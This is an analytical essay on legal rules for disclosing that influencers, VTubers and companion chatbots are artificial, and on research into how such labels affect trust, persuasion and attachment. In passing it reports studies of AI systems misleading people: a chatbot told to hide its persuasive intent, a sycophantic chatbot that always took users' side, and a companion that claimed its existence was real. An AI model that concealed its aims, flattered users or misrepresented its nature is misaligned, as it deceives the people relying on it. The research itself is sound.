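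Suppliers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The mark helps a platform recognise an AI-generated photograph, but followers cannot see the mark unless the platform turns it into a visible label.

The EU AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to label it visibly, except in a personal, non-professional activity. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition fits a fake video of a president better than a picture of an invented influencer. A portrait of an invented woman against a plain wall resembles no existing person. If the picture shows her at a real hotel or fashion show, the case for calling it a deepfake is much stronger, because it falsely shows something happening at an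 existing place or event.

The duty is lighter when a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The maker then only has to disclose that the work contains a deepfake, in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A line in the credits might be enough for a film. A studio could argue that its influencer's whole life is a work of fiction, but if followers took her for a real person, that would be good reason to think the fiction is not evident.

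The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50's notice, marking and deepfake duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the Act to give providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to begin marking the systems' output. On that timetable, all three duties apply as of December 2026. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

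### China, South Korea and India

China requires labels on AI-generated content even when the content isn't advertising. Since 1 September 2025, AI services have had to embed hidden labels in file metadata and put visible labels on content that could confuse the public. People who upload AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn viewers. Since February 2026, livestream shopping rules have also required sellers who use AI-generated presenters to keep telling viewers during the broadcast that the presenters are AI-generated.

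Another set of Chinese measures, in force since July 2026, covers human-like AI services that offer emotional interaction. Operators of these services must tell users that they are talking to an AI. In April 2026 the internet regulator also proposed labelling rules specifically for digital humans.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI services to tell users that the service uses AI and to label its output, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. These duties fall on AI businesses, so a supplement seller who uses one of their tools to create a fake doctor can escape them. In December 2025, after a spate of advertisements with AI-generated experts, the government announced that it would require people who post AI-generated advertisements to label them. It also planned to treat a recommendation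 by an undisclosed virtual human as unfair advertising. Both plans required changes to laws or official guidelines.

Since 2021 the Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's self-regulator, has required virtual influencers to tell consumers, upfront and prominently, that they are not interacting with a real human. They must also carry the usual label disclosing payment. Because the code is not a law, the council relies mainly on its members' cooperation and on referring cases to the authorities.

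In February 2026 the Indian government added binding rules for online platforms on realistic content created "artificially or algorithmically" that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Large platforms must require users to declare such content, and must check the declarations and label the content. The rules apply whether or not anyone was paid or used generative AI, so they appear to cover even unpaid holiday pictures of a virtual influencer modelled by hand.

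### Platform labels and companion chatbots

Platforms' own rules apply to unpaid posts in countries where no law requires disclosure. In March 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic altered or generated content, with an exception for clearly unrealistic content such as animation. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Meta, which owns Instagram, requires users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they have digitally created or altered. It does not require them to label still photographs, which are what virtual influencers usually post, though it may add a label itself if it detects AI.

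The California Assembly committee's analysis describes earlier state laws under which the largest generative AI services must embed hidden data about a file's origin, and large platforms must show that data to users from early 2027. Viewers could then learn that a photograph came from an AI system even if the influencer didn't say so, as long as the data survived editing and uploading.

New York and California have separate laws for companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. These laws are a poor fit for an AI VTuber that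 responds to a crowd, but they would probably cover one that also sold private chats to fans.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the main rules to an American or European audience.

| Case | Payment disclosure | New York | California, from January 2027 | EU Article 50 | Platform AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-voiced anime VTuber, sponsored stream | Yes | Probably not: the avatar does not pass for human | No: a real voice and no realistic figure | No: viewers are dealing with a person | No: plainly animated |
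| AI VTuber selling her own merchandise | Only if the connection is unclear | Probably not: the avatar does not pass for human | Possibly, if her voice sounds human | Notice unless she is obviously an AI; hidden marking | Usually not, if plainly animated |
| Photorealistic AI influencer, paid post | Yes | Yes, if the seller knows | Yes, if she appears prominently | Hidden marking; a visible label if the post is a deepfake | Usually for video, less reliably for photographs |
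| The same influencer, unpaid post | No | No | No | Hidden marking; a visible label if the post is a deepfake | Usually for video, less reliably for photographs |

The anime VTuber's stream needs only a payment label, which seems right, since viewers know that her avatar isn't her real appearance. The AI VTuber is a harder case. If she sells a T-shirt with her own face on it, her fans can see whose product it is, and they probably know she is an AI. But a newcomer may assume that an actor is speaking, and neither state's law clearly requires anyone to correct that.

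The two posts by the photorealistic influencer show that a label can come after a follower is already attached. Someone might follow her for a year and see 200 pictures of her breakfasts, her dog and her bad days before she first recommends a face cream. The American advertising laws require a label on the face cream post, but not on the 200 earlier posts that made the follower fond of her. Europe's rules and the platforms' rules can apply from the first post, but for still photographs they may result in only a hidden mark.

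### Attachments that no rule covers

The most common bond with a synthetic persona is probably a fan's attachment to a human-voiced VTuber. No disclosure rule applies when a stream has no sponsor. The fan can watch for six hours and send $200 in superchats, and nobody has to tell him who owns the character, whether a company scripts her affection for her fans, or how much of his money reaches the performer. A label saying the character is artificial would add nothing, because he already knows that the face is a drawing.

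A devoted fan of Neuro-sama is in much the same position. Where a rule requires notice that she is an AI, her operator can give the notice or argue that the fact is obvious. The rules on AI notices then require nothing more, however attached the fan becomes.

A photorealistic influencer modelled by hand can also fall outside most of these rules. New York's law does not apply to her outside advertisements, and California's law, Article 50 and China's labelling measures do not apply if no AI is involved. If she posts still images on Instagram, Meta's rule on video does not cover them. Followers can be just as wrong about whether she exists as they would be if a generative model had drawn her, but among the rules described here only India's would clearly require a label.

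An American company could run an anime VTuber with a language model and let fans believe that an actor was behind her. The laws on synthetic performers would not apply as long as she advertised nothing. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to deceive people about the bots' artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and a prosecutor might argue that a superchat is a sale. That argument would be hard to make if she never mentioned money and only kept her fans company every night, though in Europe she would still have to tell them that she was artificial.

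## Whether saying a persona is artificial changes trust, behaviour or attachment

Learning that an influencer is computer-generated could change whether followers believe its recommendations, whether they click its links, and how attached they feel to it. Each of these effects can occur without the others. A follower might stop buying the face cream it recommends but still miss its daily posts, or lose all feeling for the character but still use its discount code to save money. Experiments on artificiality labels have mostly measured clicks and credibility, which researchers can record in minutes, and have hardly studied attachment that took years to form.

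### Clicks and plays

The largest test was a field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers, which Wang, Jung and Bapna report in *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*. They varied how realistic a virtual influencer looked and whether people learned that she was an AI. More human-looking influencers attracted more engagement. Disclosure cut link clicks by more than 20% and three-second video plays by more than 6%, and it hurt highly realistic influencers most.

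A smaller study could miss an effect of this size. The headphone test drew only 89 clicks, so a 20% fall would have meant about 18 fewer, a difference that could easily have been chance. But clicks and plays are minor actions. A three-second play shows little more than that someone did not scroll past, and neither measure shows whether sales fell.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate online experiment to find out why people clicked less, and they attribute the fall to violated expectations. A realistic face leads people to expect a human being, so a label saying otherwise is an unpleasant surprise, and a more convincing face makes the surprise greater. An anime face creates no such expectation, so the label has less to contradict.

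People may also have reacted more calmly. Someone who reads that an influencer is an AI may decide that her recommendation is worth little and scroll on without bad feeling. The difference matters because surprise should fade as labels become common, whereas a considered judgement that the character has never used the product should last.

The results for people already familiar with virtual influencers favour surprise as the explanation. Among them, highly realistic influencers with a disclosure got more engagement than less human-looking ones, which Wang and colleagues describe as a reversal of the negative effect. However, this compares two kinds of character, so it does not show that a label makes experienced people click more. People who have followed virtual influencers before probably also like them more than most people do, so their experience may not be the cause of the higher engagement.

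### Effort and connection

Human creators lose engagement too when people learn that they used AI. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring disclosure, and included experiments. A later version of the research, summarised in Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and eight experiments. Posts that people knew were made with AI received 7 to 8% fewer likes. People felt 14.5% less connected to the creators and thought they had put in 15.6% less effort.

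Carney and colleagues conclude that the label reduces engagement by weakening parasocial connection, partly because people think the creator made less effort. They tested and rejected other explanations, including doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI. Engagement fell less when the disclosure suggested that the creator had worked hard.

This explanation suits some synthetic personas better than others. A studio that spends a week on each picture of its influencer could say so, but someone who generates fifty pictures in a morning could not honestly claim the same effort. Neuro-sama's fans already have effort to admire, since many credit her developer with setting up the jokes. But the creators in this research were mostly real people using a tool. Followers who learn that an influencer is herself AI-generated lose the real person they felt connected to, which doesn't happen when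 they learn that a real woman made a picture with AI. The fall in connection could therefore be larger for a photorealistic influencer, or there might be none for a character everyone knows is artificial.

MediaCat's *AI disclosure* summarises eight studies by Patil and Rice, some with data from Meta. People who learned that an advertisement used AI assumed that it had taken little effort and that the product was poor. Click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points. That drop cannot be typical of online advertising, because the click-through rate in the headphone test was only 1.4% to begin with. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines.

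The effect of a label also depends on the content of the post. Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that researchers at Copenhagen Business School found people were less willing to like or share posts labelled as AI-generated, or even as AI-enhanced, and that the drop was largest for emotional posts. The underlying paper, *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, describes two experiments in which 325 and 371 people viewed Instagram profiles. Much of what virtual influencers post between advertisements is emotional, so an average across all content may understate how much a label would reduce engagement with their posts.

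Other experiments have found that disclosure barely reduces engagement. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which a label saying only that AI made a post had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people found more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and were no less inclined to engage. But that study compared basic, moderate and detailed labels, so it shows only that adding detail to a label does little to reduce engagement.

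These findings may contradict each other less than they seem to. A million TikTok posts are enough to detect a 7% fall, but answers from a hundred people are not. Many of the null results also concern news or public information, where readers have no bond with a creator to lose.

### Credibility

Experiments on virtual influencers more consistently find that artificiality labels reduce trust. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025), from the University of Amsterdam, reports two online experiments with American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram. In the first, 245 women saw a virtual influencer with a prominent or subtle label, or a human influencer. The second had 429 participants and also tested whether it mattered that the product was digital.

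Participants found the prominently labelled influencer less credible than the subtly labelled one or the human. The comparison between the subtly labelled influencer and the human gave mixed results. Lower credibility was associated with a lower opinion of the brand and less willingness to buy. The type of product did not change the effect, although the researchers had thought a virtual influencer might be a better match for a digital product.

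The subtle label did less damage, which an advertiser could take as a reason to choose small print. A regulator should first find out why. The label is a good one if women read it and cared less because it was tactfully worded, but if they never noticed it, they kept their trust only because the disclosure failed. The first experiment also had no unlabelled virtual influencer, so it measured the effect of making a label more prominent, not of adding one.

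Two other studies did measure what happens when people find out that an influencer is artificial. In *The AI disclosure effect* (2025), a thesis, 364 American members of Generation Z rated an influencer after seeing no disclosure, a subtle one or an explicit one. The researcher then told everybody that the influencer was artificial and asked the same questions again. Trust, perceived expertise and willingness to engage all fell after this late disclosure. Muniz, Stewart and Magalhães (2024), in *Are they humans or are they robots?*, used a similar approach with two American groups of 75 and 101 people and a Brazilian group of 83. After the disclosure, the Americans saw the influencer as less human and, in turn, less credible, and they trusted the brand less. The Brazilians also saw her as less human, but this had no clear effect on their trust in the brand.

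The Brazilian result may reflect culture, as the researchers suggest, or just a small sample. In both studies, people answered the same questions before and after the revelation, so they could have guessed which way their answers were expected to move. Even so, both studies' results agree with those of the Amsterdam experiments, where each woman saw only one version.

Outside influencer marketing, the best-known work on AI disclosure and trust is by Schilke and Reimann. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that they ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people trusted others less after learning they had used AI, because using it seemed less legitimate. The effect was the same whether or not people already suspected AI use. *Unspectacular Feed* adds that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *LLM or Human?* (2026)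 notes that the loss was smaller among people with positive views of AI. Neuro-sama's regular viewers presumably have such views, and her developer has little left to disclose.

### Effects on personas without a label

Labelling some personas can change how people judge the unlabelled ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect" from research on credibility warnings. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more believable, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. If artificiality labels have the same effect, a rule that covers only AI could make a photorealistic influencer whom artists modelled by hand seem more real, because her followers would see labels on her AI-generated rivals but not on her.

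In an experiment described in the same paper, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles that were all written by humans. People trusted hosts less when told that an AI had written the profile, but only if they thought the set mixed human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content, so a label there should reduce trust more than it would where everyone expects AI, such as on Neuro-sama's channel.

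Labels may even make some false claims more believable. In an experiment reported by The Debrief, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about subjects such as food safety and heart health. Some posts carried a prominent notice that they had been detected as AI-generated. The notice often made false posts more credible, and it made accurate ones less credible. Some readers may think of AI as a well-read and neutral source, so the notice would add authority to a doubtful claim. The result casts doubt on using labels to protect people from invented doctors, although the experiment did not test a doctor's face or voice.

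### Changing people's minds

People can trust a speaker less and still agree with what she says. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o, a language model, had written in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

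On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from about −1.7 to 2.0. The study could therefore have missed a small reduction in the effect, but not a reduction of a quarter. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Older people, however, responded less well to a message with an AI label than to the same message with a human label.

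Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so readers had not simply ignored it. The label was also new information for many of them. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message and only 31% thought an AI had.

The messages in this experiment used facts and reasoning, which a reader can judge without knowing who wrote them. The credibility of an influencer's claim that a cream softened her skin depends on who she is. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more than it weakened these messages. An artificiality label might therefore make an influencer's beauty tips less persuasive without affecting her political arguments.

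In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the European Union's "AI-generated" label and then a banner throughout the chat. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

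| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Nearly everyone who saw the AI label remembered it, but it added almost nothing to what they knew. Between 98% and 99% of people in every group, including those without a label, said they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. The instructions did contain new information, and people who read them argued back more in their own minds, rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

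For a synthetic persona, the equivalent of those instructions would be disclosures of who operates it and who pays for it, since these reveal who wants what from the audience. The experiment does not show which part of the disclosure worked, because people saw the position, the method and the order to conceal together. The order to conceal may have annoyed them more than the rest. Even with the disclosure, the chatbot kept about half of its influence, and people may pay less attention to such a notice after seeing it many times.

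A warning can also reduce trust without reducing influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, found it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they were no less sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise.

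Perhaps this warning failed where the leaked instructions succeeded because it was vague. People told "It may agree with you" can still think it agreed with them because they were right. They may also find it harder to give up flattery about their own behaviour than a new opinion about drug imports. If either explanation is correct, a notice that an influencer "may be promoting products" would do little, but one saying "the company that makes this cream writes her posts" might do more.

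### Feeling heard

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people how much the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for. None of the banners reduced those feelings. This matters for attachment because a fan who feels that a streamer cares about her has a reason to come back even if she doubts the streamer's objectivity.

An AI label can make people feel less heard, or find a reply less empathetic, when they might otherwise have credited a human. The University of Southern California (2024) describes a study in which AI messages made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans did, but people felt less heard once they learned that a message came from an AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a later experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the labels at random. People found the replies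 labelled as human more empathetic, though less so if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them.

Labelling replies as AI-written makes people feel less heard, but good replies can make up for this. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people in one study felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when both were accurately labelled.

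Suppose a viewer wrongly believes that an actor is behind an AI VTuber and writes in a superchat that his grandmother has died. If he gets a kind reply, he may feel that somebody was sorry. An AI label would weaken that feeling, though he might reasonably say he would rather have known. The same label on Neuro-sama's channel should have much less effect, because her viewers never thought a person was answering. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether feeling less heard at first makes them less attached a year later.

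### Reminding people who already know

New York's and California's rules on reminders from companion chatbots are based on the idea that people will grow less close to a chatbot if they remember that it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

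Critics of mandatory disclosure first object that users of companion chatbots already know the chatbots are artificial. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots understand that their companions are not human and become strongly attached anyway. Neuro-sama's fans are a similar example.

They also argue that a reminder could strengthen attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human, and so will not judge them, tease them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that nobody human is listening might encourage conversations that deepen the bond. The four-week British trial of warmer and cooler chatbots fits the first part of this argument. Kirk and colleagues found that participants were very comfortable sharing personal information with every version, averaging 68 on a 100-point scale, compared with 42 to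 50 for other signs of attachment, such as feeling understood or relying on the chatbot. Emotional conversations also deepened attachment. But the trial did not test reminders, so it is a guess that a reminder would make people confide more.

The most serious objection to reminders is that they may upset people at a bad moment, since someone who feels supported by a chatbot may also be sad that it is not a person. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companion users, felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they refer to the death of a young person who had written about wanting to join a chatbot.

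These are reasons to test reminders, but they don't show that reminders cause harm. The participant who felt sad about venting to an AI was already thinking about what it was, so the remark shows that the knowledge can be painful, but not that a reminder adds to the pain. A single tragic case can't show what a reminder would have done. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't propose abolishing reminders. They want researchers to find out when to send them and when to withhold them. According to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, they also want to know how reminders affect the way emotional dependence grows and which wording is best.

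Reminders that a persona is artificial probably carry different risks when the persona is an AI VTuber. A banner on a public stream reaches thousands of people at once and does not interrupt anyone while they are confiding in the persona. It is also less likely to come at an especially good or bad moment for any one viewer. Neuro-sama jokes about being an AI throughout her streams, so her fans have had far more reminders than New York's law would give them, and they still call her a daughter. This is reason to doubt that reminders end this kind of attachment, though nobody knows whether her fans would be even more attached if she never mentioned being an AI.

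### A stranger's post and a fan of two years

In most of these experiments, people met an influencer for the first time and saw a label within minutes. They knew only her face, a caption and the word "AI", so the label made up a large part of their impression. Someone who has been a fan for two years has hundreds of hours of jokes, habits and shared occasions to weigh against the label. They may also have friends among the other fans, who will still be there after the disclosure.

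How a label affects a fan depends on what she believed before. A fan of Neuro-sama learned on the first day that the character is artificial, so the label adds nothing new. But a fan who has believed for two years that a photorealistic influencer was a real woman may be affected more than a stranger would be. She may feel foolish or betrayed, as some of Uruha Rushia's fans did over a much smaller discovery. She may also refuse to believe the label, or decide that she likes the character anyway.

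An average across all fans can hide this. Suppose that 90 of an influencer's 100 fans already know that she is artificial and 10 do not. A label leaves the 90 unmoved, but reduces the attachment of the other 10 by three points on a seven-point scale. The average fall is

(90 × 0 + 10 × 3) ÷ 100 = 0.3

The average effect would look small, even though the effect was large for everyone who learned something from the label. Almost all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot users already knew the chatbot was artificial, so the results are a reasonable guide to openly artificial characters but a poor guide to characters that pass for human.

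One-off experiments also don't capture the people who never become fans. The field experiment suggests that some viewers will scroll past a persona labelled as artificial from its first post, and so never grow attached. A label added after two years can't have that effect on people who are already attached. Labelling could therefore prevent many attachments even if it ends very few existing ones.

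The evidence on payment labels has the same gap. In *Sponsorship disclosure in virtual influencer marketing*, a study of 159 people, those who saw a virtual influencer's unsponsored content reported more parasocial interaction than those who saw sponsored content, but that too was a momentary feeling.

### The missing experiment

To find out how a label affects attachment, researchers would need to study people for months. They could create a photorealistic, AI-run influencer who mostly posts about her daily life and occasionally recommends a product, then recruit volunteers to follow her for six months. A random third of the volunteers would see a clear label on every post from the start, and another third would see it from the fifth month on. The rest would learn that she is artificial only at the end.

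Comparing the first group with the other two after four months would show whether knowing from the start prevents a bond. Comparing the second and third groups at the end would show whether learning the truth weakens an existing bond. No published study seems to have made either comparison.

The researchers would have to record each outcome separately. For trust, they could ask volunteers how credible the influencer was. For behaviour, they could give each volunteer a discount code and a small monthly allowance to keep or send to her, and count what they spent. For attachment, they could use statements like those in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study that followed users of AI companions over time. One is "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me". Others are about spending more time with the companion than intended, or becoming restless without it. Those are closer to measures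 of dependency, which the researchers could also test by having volunteers spend a week away from the influencer.

Researchers would also need to know whether people believed the persona was human. Asking everyone each month would soon make them suspicious, so researchers could ask a different small sample each month and everyone at the end.

The number of volunteers depends on how small an effect is worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

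2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people

If 40% dropped out, the researchers would have to start with 654 people in each group, or 1,962 altogether. That is realistic, since Kirk and colleagues recruited slightly more for their trial. But if half of the unlabelled volunteers guessed that the influencer was artificial, they would already know what the label discloses, and the average effect might halve. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people. It would therefore help to choose a character whom most people take for human.

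The researchers should keep tracking all the volunteers they assigned, including those who stop watching. If the label leads half of the first group to stop watching in the first week, those who stay will be unusually keen, and comparing only them with everyone in the other groups would make the label look harmless.

An ethics committee might well object to letting hundreds of people grow fond of a woman who does not exist. A platform could avoid any new deception by studying personas that already have followers and no label. It could show a label to a random half of each persona's followers for three months, then to everyone. The study would include people who have been fans for two years, which a study of a new character could not. It would be possible only where no law already requires the label, as with unpaid posts in the United States.

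Followers talk to one another, however, and the first person to see the label would probably mention it in the comments. The platform could instead label 50 personas in one month and 50 similar ones three months later, and compare the two groups' followers in between. Each persona's followers would then learn that it was artificial at about the same time. The estimate would be less precise, because the platform would be comparing 100 communities of fans instead of millions of separate people, and one scandal could distort the result.

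## The argument for mandatory disclosure, premise by premise

People who want mandatory disclosure tend to argue both that audiences have a right to know what they are dealing with and that knowing will protect them. These reasons depend on different evidence, so it helps to set them out separately.

The argument from respect runs as follows:

1. Whether a persona is artificial, who pays it and who controls it are facts that bear on whether to trust it or send it money.
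2. People are entitled to know such facts about those they trust and pay, whatever they then do.
3. Some audiences do not know these facts, and some operators will not volunteer them.
4. A law can make operators disclose them without doing a greater wrong to somebody else.
5. So the law should require disclosure.

The argument from protection has the same conclusion:

1. Synthetic personas lead some people to believe or buy things they should not, and some fans become dependent or spend money they need.
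2. This happens partly because these people lack facts that operators could disclose.
3. A compulsory notice would inform them.
4. Once informed, they would be less easily persuaded, less dependent or less badly harmed.
5. The rule would not do as much harm as it prevented.
6. So the law should require disclosure.

If a perfect trial found that viewers read and understood a notice but then behaved exactly as before, the argument from protection would fail, because it depends on a change in behaviour. The argument from respect would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on such a change. Similarly, a surgeon's explanation of the risks of an operation is still worthwhile if the patient then goes ahead with it.

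### Which facts people are entitled to know

The philosopher Thomas Hill asked in *Autonomy and benevolent lies* (1991) why a lie can seem wrong even when the liar breaks no promise and expects no harm. His answer, according to *A Time to Lie* (2011), is that respecting people's autonomy involves giving them a realistic picture of their situation. Suppose a woman writes every evening to a photorealistic synthetic influencer she believes is a lonely student in Lisbon. Even if the replies cheer her up, she is deciding how to spend her evenings with a false picture of what she is doing.

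Many people seem to share Hill's view. Across seven studies with 2,260 participants, *Paternalistic lies* found that people appreciated lies that clearly benefited them, but resented lies that the liar had merely judged to be good for them, even when they got the outcome they preferred. They thought such liars had violated their autonomy, misjudged what they wanted and acted without good intentions. This is evidence that people want to hear the truth, but it does not establish that they have a right to it.

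Hill's argument is about lying, but a disclosure law requires people to volunteer facts. Nobody is entitled to every fact that might affect whom they pay. Some of Uruha Rushia's fans would surely have said that a boyfriend was relevant to whether they sent her money. If people were entitled to every fact they considered relevant, she would have had to announce her relationships.

The entitlement therefore needs a limit. It could reasonably cover what is on offer, who profits from it and who controls it, but not the performer's private life. A diner may be curious whether the waiter is married, but is entitled to know only what is in the food. A performer has a strong interest in keeping her relationships private, while a company that owns a character and charges the public for it has no comparable interest in hiding its ownership.

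### When fiction deceives nobody

Viewers who can see that an avatar is a drawing are not deceived when it claims to come from Atlantis. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that Bakir and McStay, two researchers on emotional AI, accept illusions that people knowingly enjoy, for example as entertainment. They object when designers exploit people's tendency to see machines as human in a way that blurs fiction with reality and draws users into exploitative engagement.

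Many people already know that a persona is synthetic, which is a good objection to labelling every one. A notice that Hatsune Miku is computer-made would inform almost nobody. Strong feelings for a persona do not show that someone has mistaken it for a person. One man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* sent his AI companion photographs of his terrible staff meals, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. A notice would not have corrected a false belief in his case. He said they both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists".

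But the defence covers only what the audience knows to be pretend. Viewers can tell from an anime face that the body and biography are invented, but not whether a person is reading the chat. When a photorealistic influencer posts pictures of her breakfast, they can't tell either from the pictures. Some AI characters also deny that they are fictional. Another participant's companion told her that its existence was "simply the truth". Requiring disclosure that a persona is artificial is therefore justified where a reasonable viewer could be mistaken, which is close to the test in the EU's AI Act.

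### Speech, cost and anonymity

Even if people are entitled to know a fact, forcing someone to state it may be wrong. In the United States, this is also a constitutional question. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) argues that the First Amendment covers speech made through bots, and that laws requiring bots to identify themselves are poorly suited to lawmakers' stated goals.

Some bots also work only if readers are unsure whether they are bots. Lamo and Calo describe a study in which the political scientist Kevin Munger created Twitter bots that posed as black or white men and rebuked users who had posted a racist slur. The rebukes reduced use of the slur most when they seemed to come from white men with many followers. Requiring each profile to say "I am a bot" could have ruined the experiment. It could also ruin the work of an artist who ran an invented woman's account to show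 how readily strangers confide in someone attractive.

The objection is weaker when a persona makes money. In Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*, Calo notes that speech protections differ for accounts that promote products. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* offers California's narrow bot law as a possible template, and *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, recommends expanding the law's commercial part. A disclosure rule could likewise apply only to personas that take money, including superchats and memberships, so the artist would need no label until she started charging.

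The burden of complying is a smaller problem, but it falls unevenly. Adding a label is easy, while working out what the law requires may take a student with 200 viewers as long as it takes a large agency. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) points out that such fixed costs favour big firms, and mentions that New York City's calorie-labelling law applies only to restaurant chains with at least 15 branches. A law on personas could similarly exempt channels with very low incomes.

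Anonymity is a more serious concern, because a rule requiring performers to be named would help harassers find them. Even a rule requiring only an AI label could do the same. Calo warns that requiring an account's owner to prove it is not a bot could force them to reveal their identity. If a hostile viewer reported an independent VTuber as an unlabelled AI, her easiest defence would be to show her face. A platform could instead check privately that a human performs the character and tell the regulator only that. Regulators should also require some evidence before they investigate, or false reports would become another way to harass performers.

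### Fans who already know, and notices that fail

Neuro-sama's fans know that she is an AI and are attached to her anyway, so the protection argument's premise that ignorance contributes to the harm is false for them. The best reply is that a label may still affect newcomers. In the large field experiment, disclosure cut clicks on virtual influencers' links by more than a fifth, so it might also lead fewer people to start following such influencers or believe what they say about products. This result gives some support to disclosure as protection against persuasion, but it is not evidence that labels prevent dependency.

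Ben-Shahar and Schneider attack mandatory disclosure much more broadly. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, and reviewed research on whether these rules work in areas such as loans, medical consent and contracts. Four years later, Ben-Shahar wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

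Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that it requires too many people to do too many things correctly. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, sellers have to present them properly, and ordinary people have to notice, understand and use them. People also have to do this for mortgages, medicines, phones and everything else they buy, so even a good notice about a virtual influencer has to compete for their attention.

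Disclosure can also displace better rules, because lawmakers who have required a notice may feel they have dealt with the problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that courts may be less willing to strike down an oppressive contract term if the seller disclosed it properly. By analogy, a company that designed an idol to exploit lonely fans might answer every complaint by pointing to her AI label.

They do accept that very simple information sometimes works. Hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants seem to have influenced customers and made the restaurants cleaner. An AI label is just as short but less useful. Everybody prefers a clean kitchen, whereas someone who learns that a streamer is an AI still has to work out whether that makes her worse company or her advice less reliable. The label "The company that makes this cream writes her posts" is a little longer but much closer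 to a hygiene grade.

Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies and business ethics, replies in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that the two authors overreach. He cites Energy Star labels and fuel economy figures as apparent successes, and argues that requiring firms to publish information can make them review their own conduct. His examples of passports and tax returns are less relevant because they inform governments, not shoppers. The better examples still cast doubt on the claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed", but they give no reason to expect labels on personas to work.

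Some of this evidence also bears on the argument from respect. A notice that nobody reads doesn't give people the knowledge they are entitled to. But if people read and understand the notice and then disregard it, respect requires nothing more. A regulator who relies on this argument should therefore test whether viewers can say afterwards who runs a persona, not whether they spent less on her.

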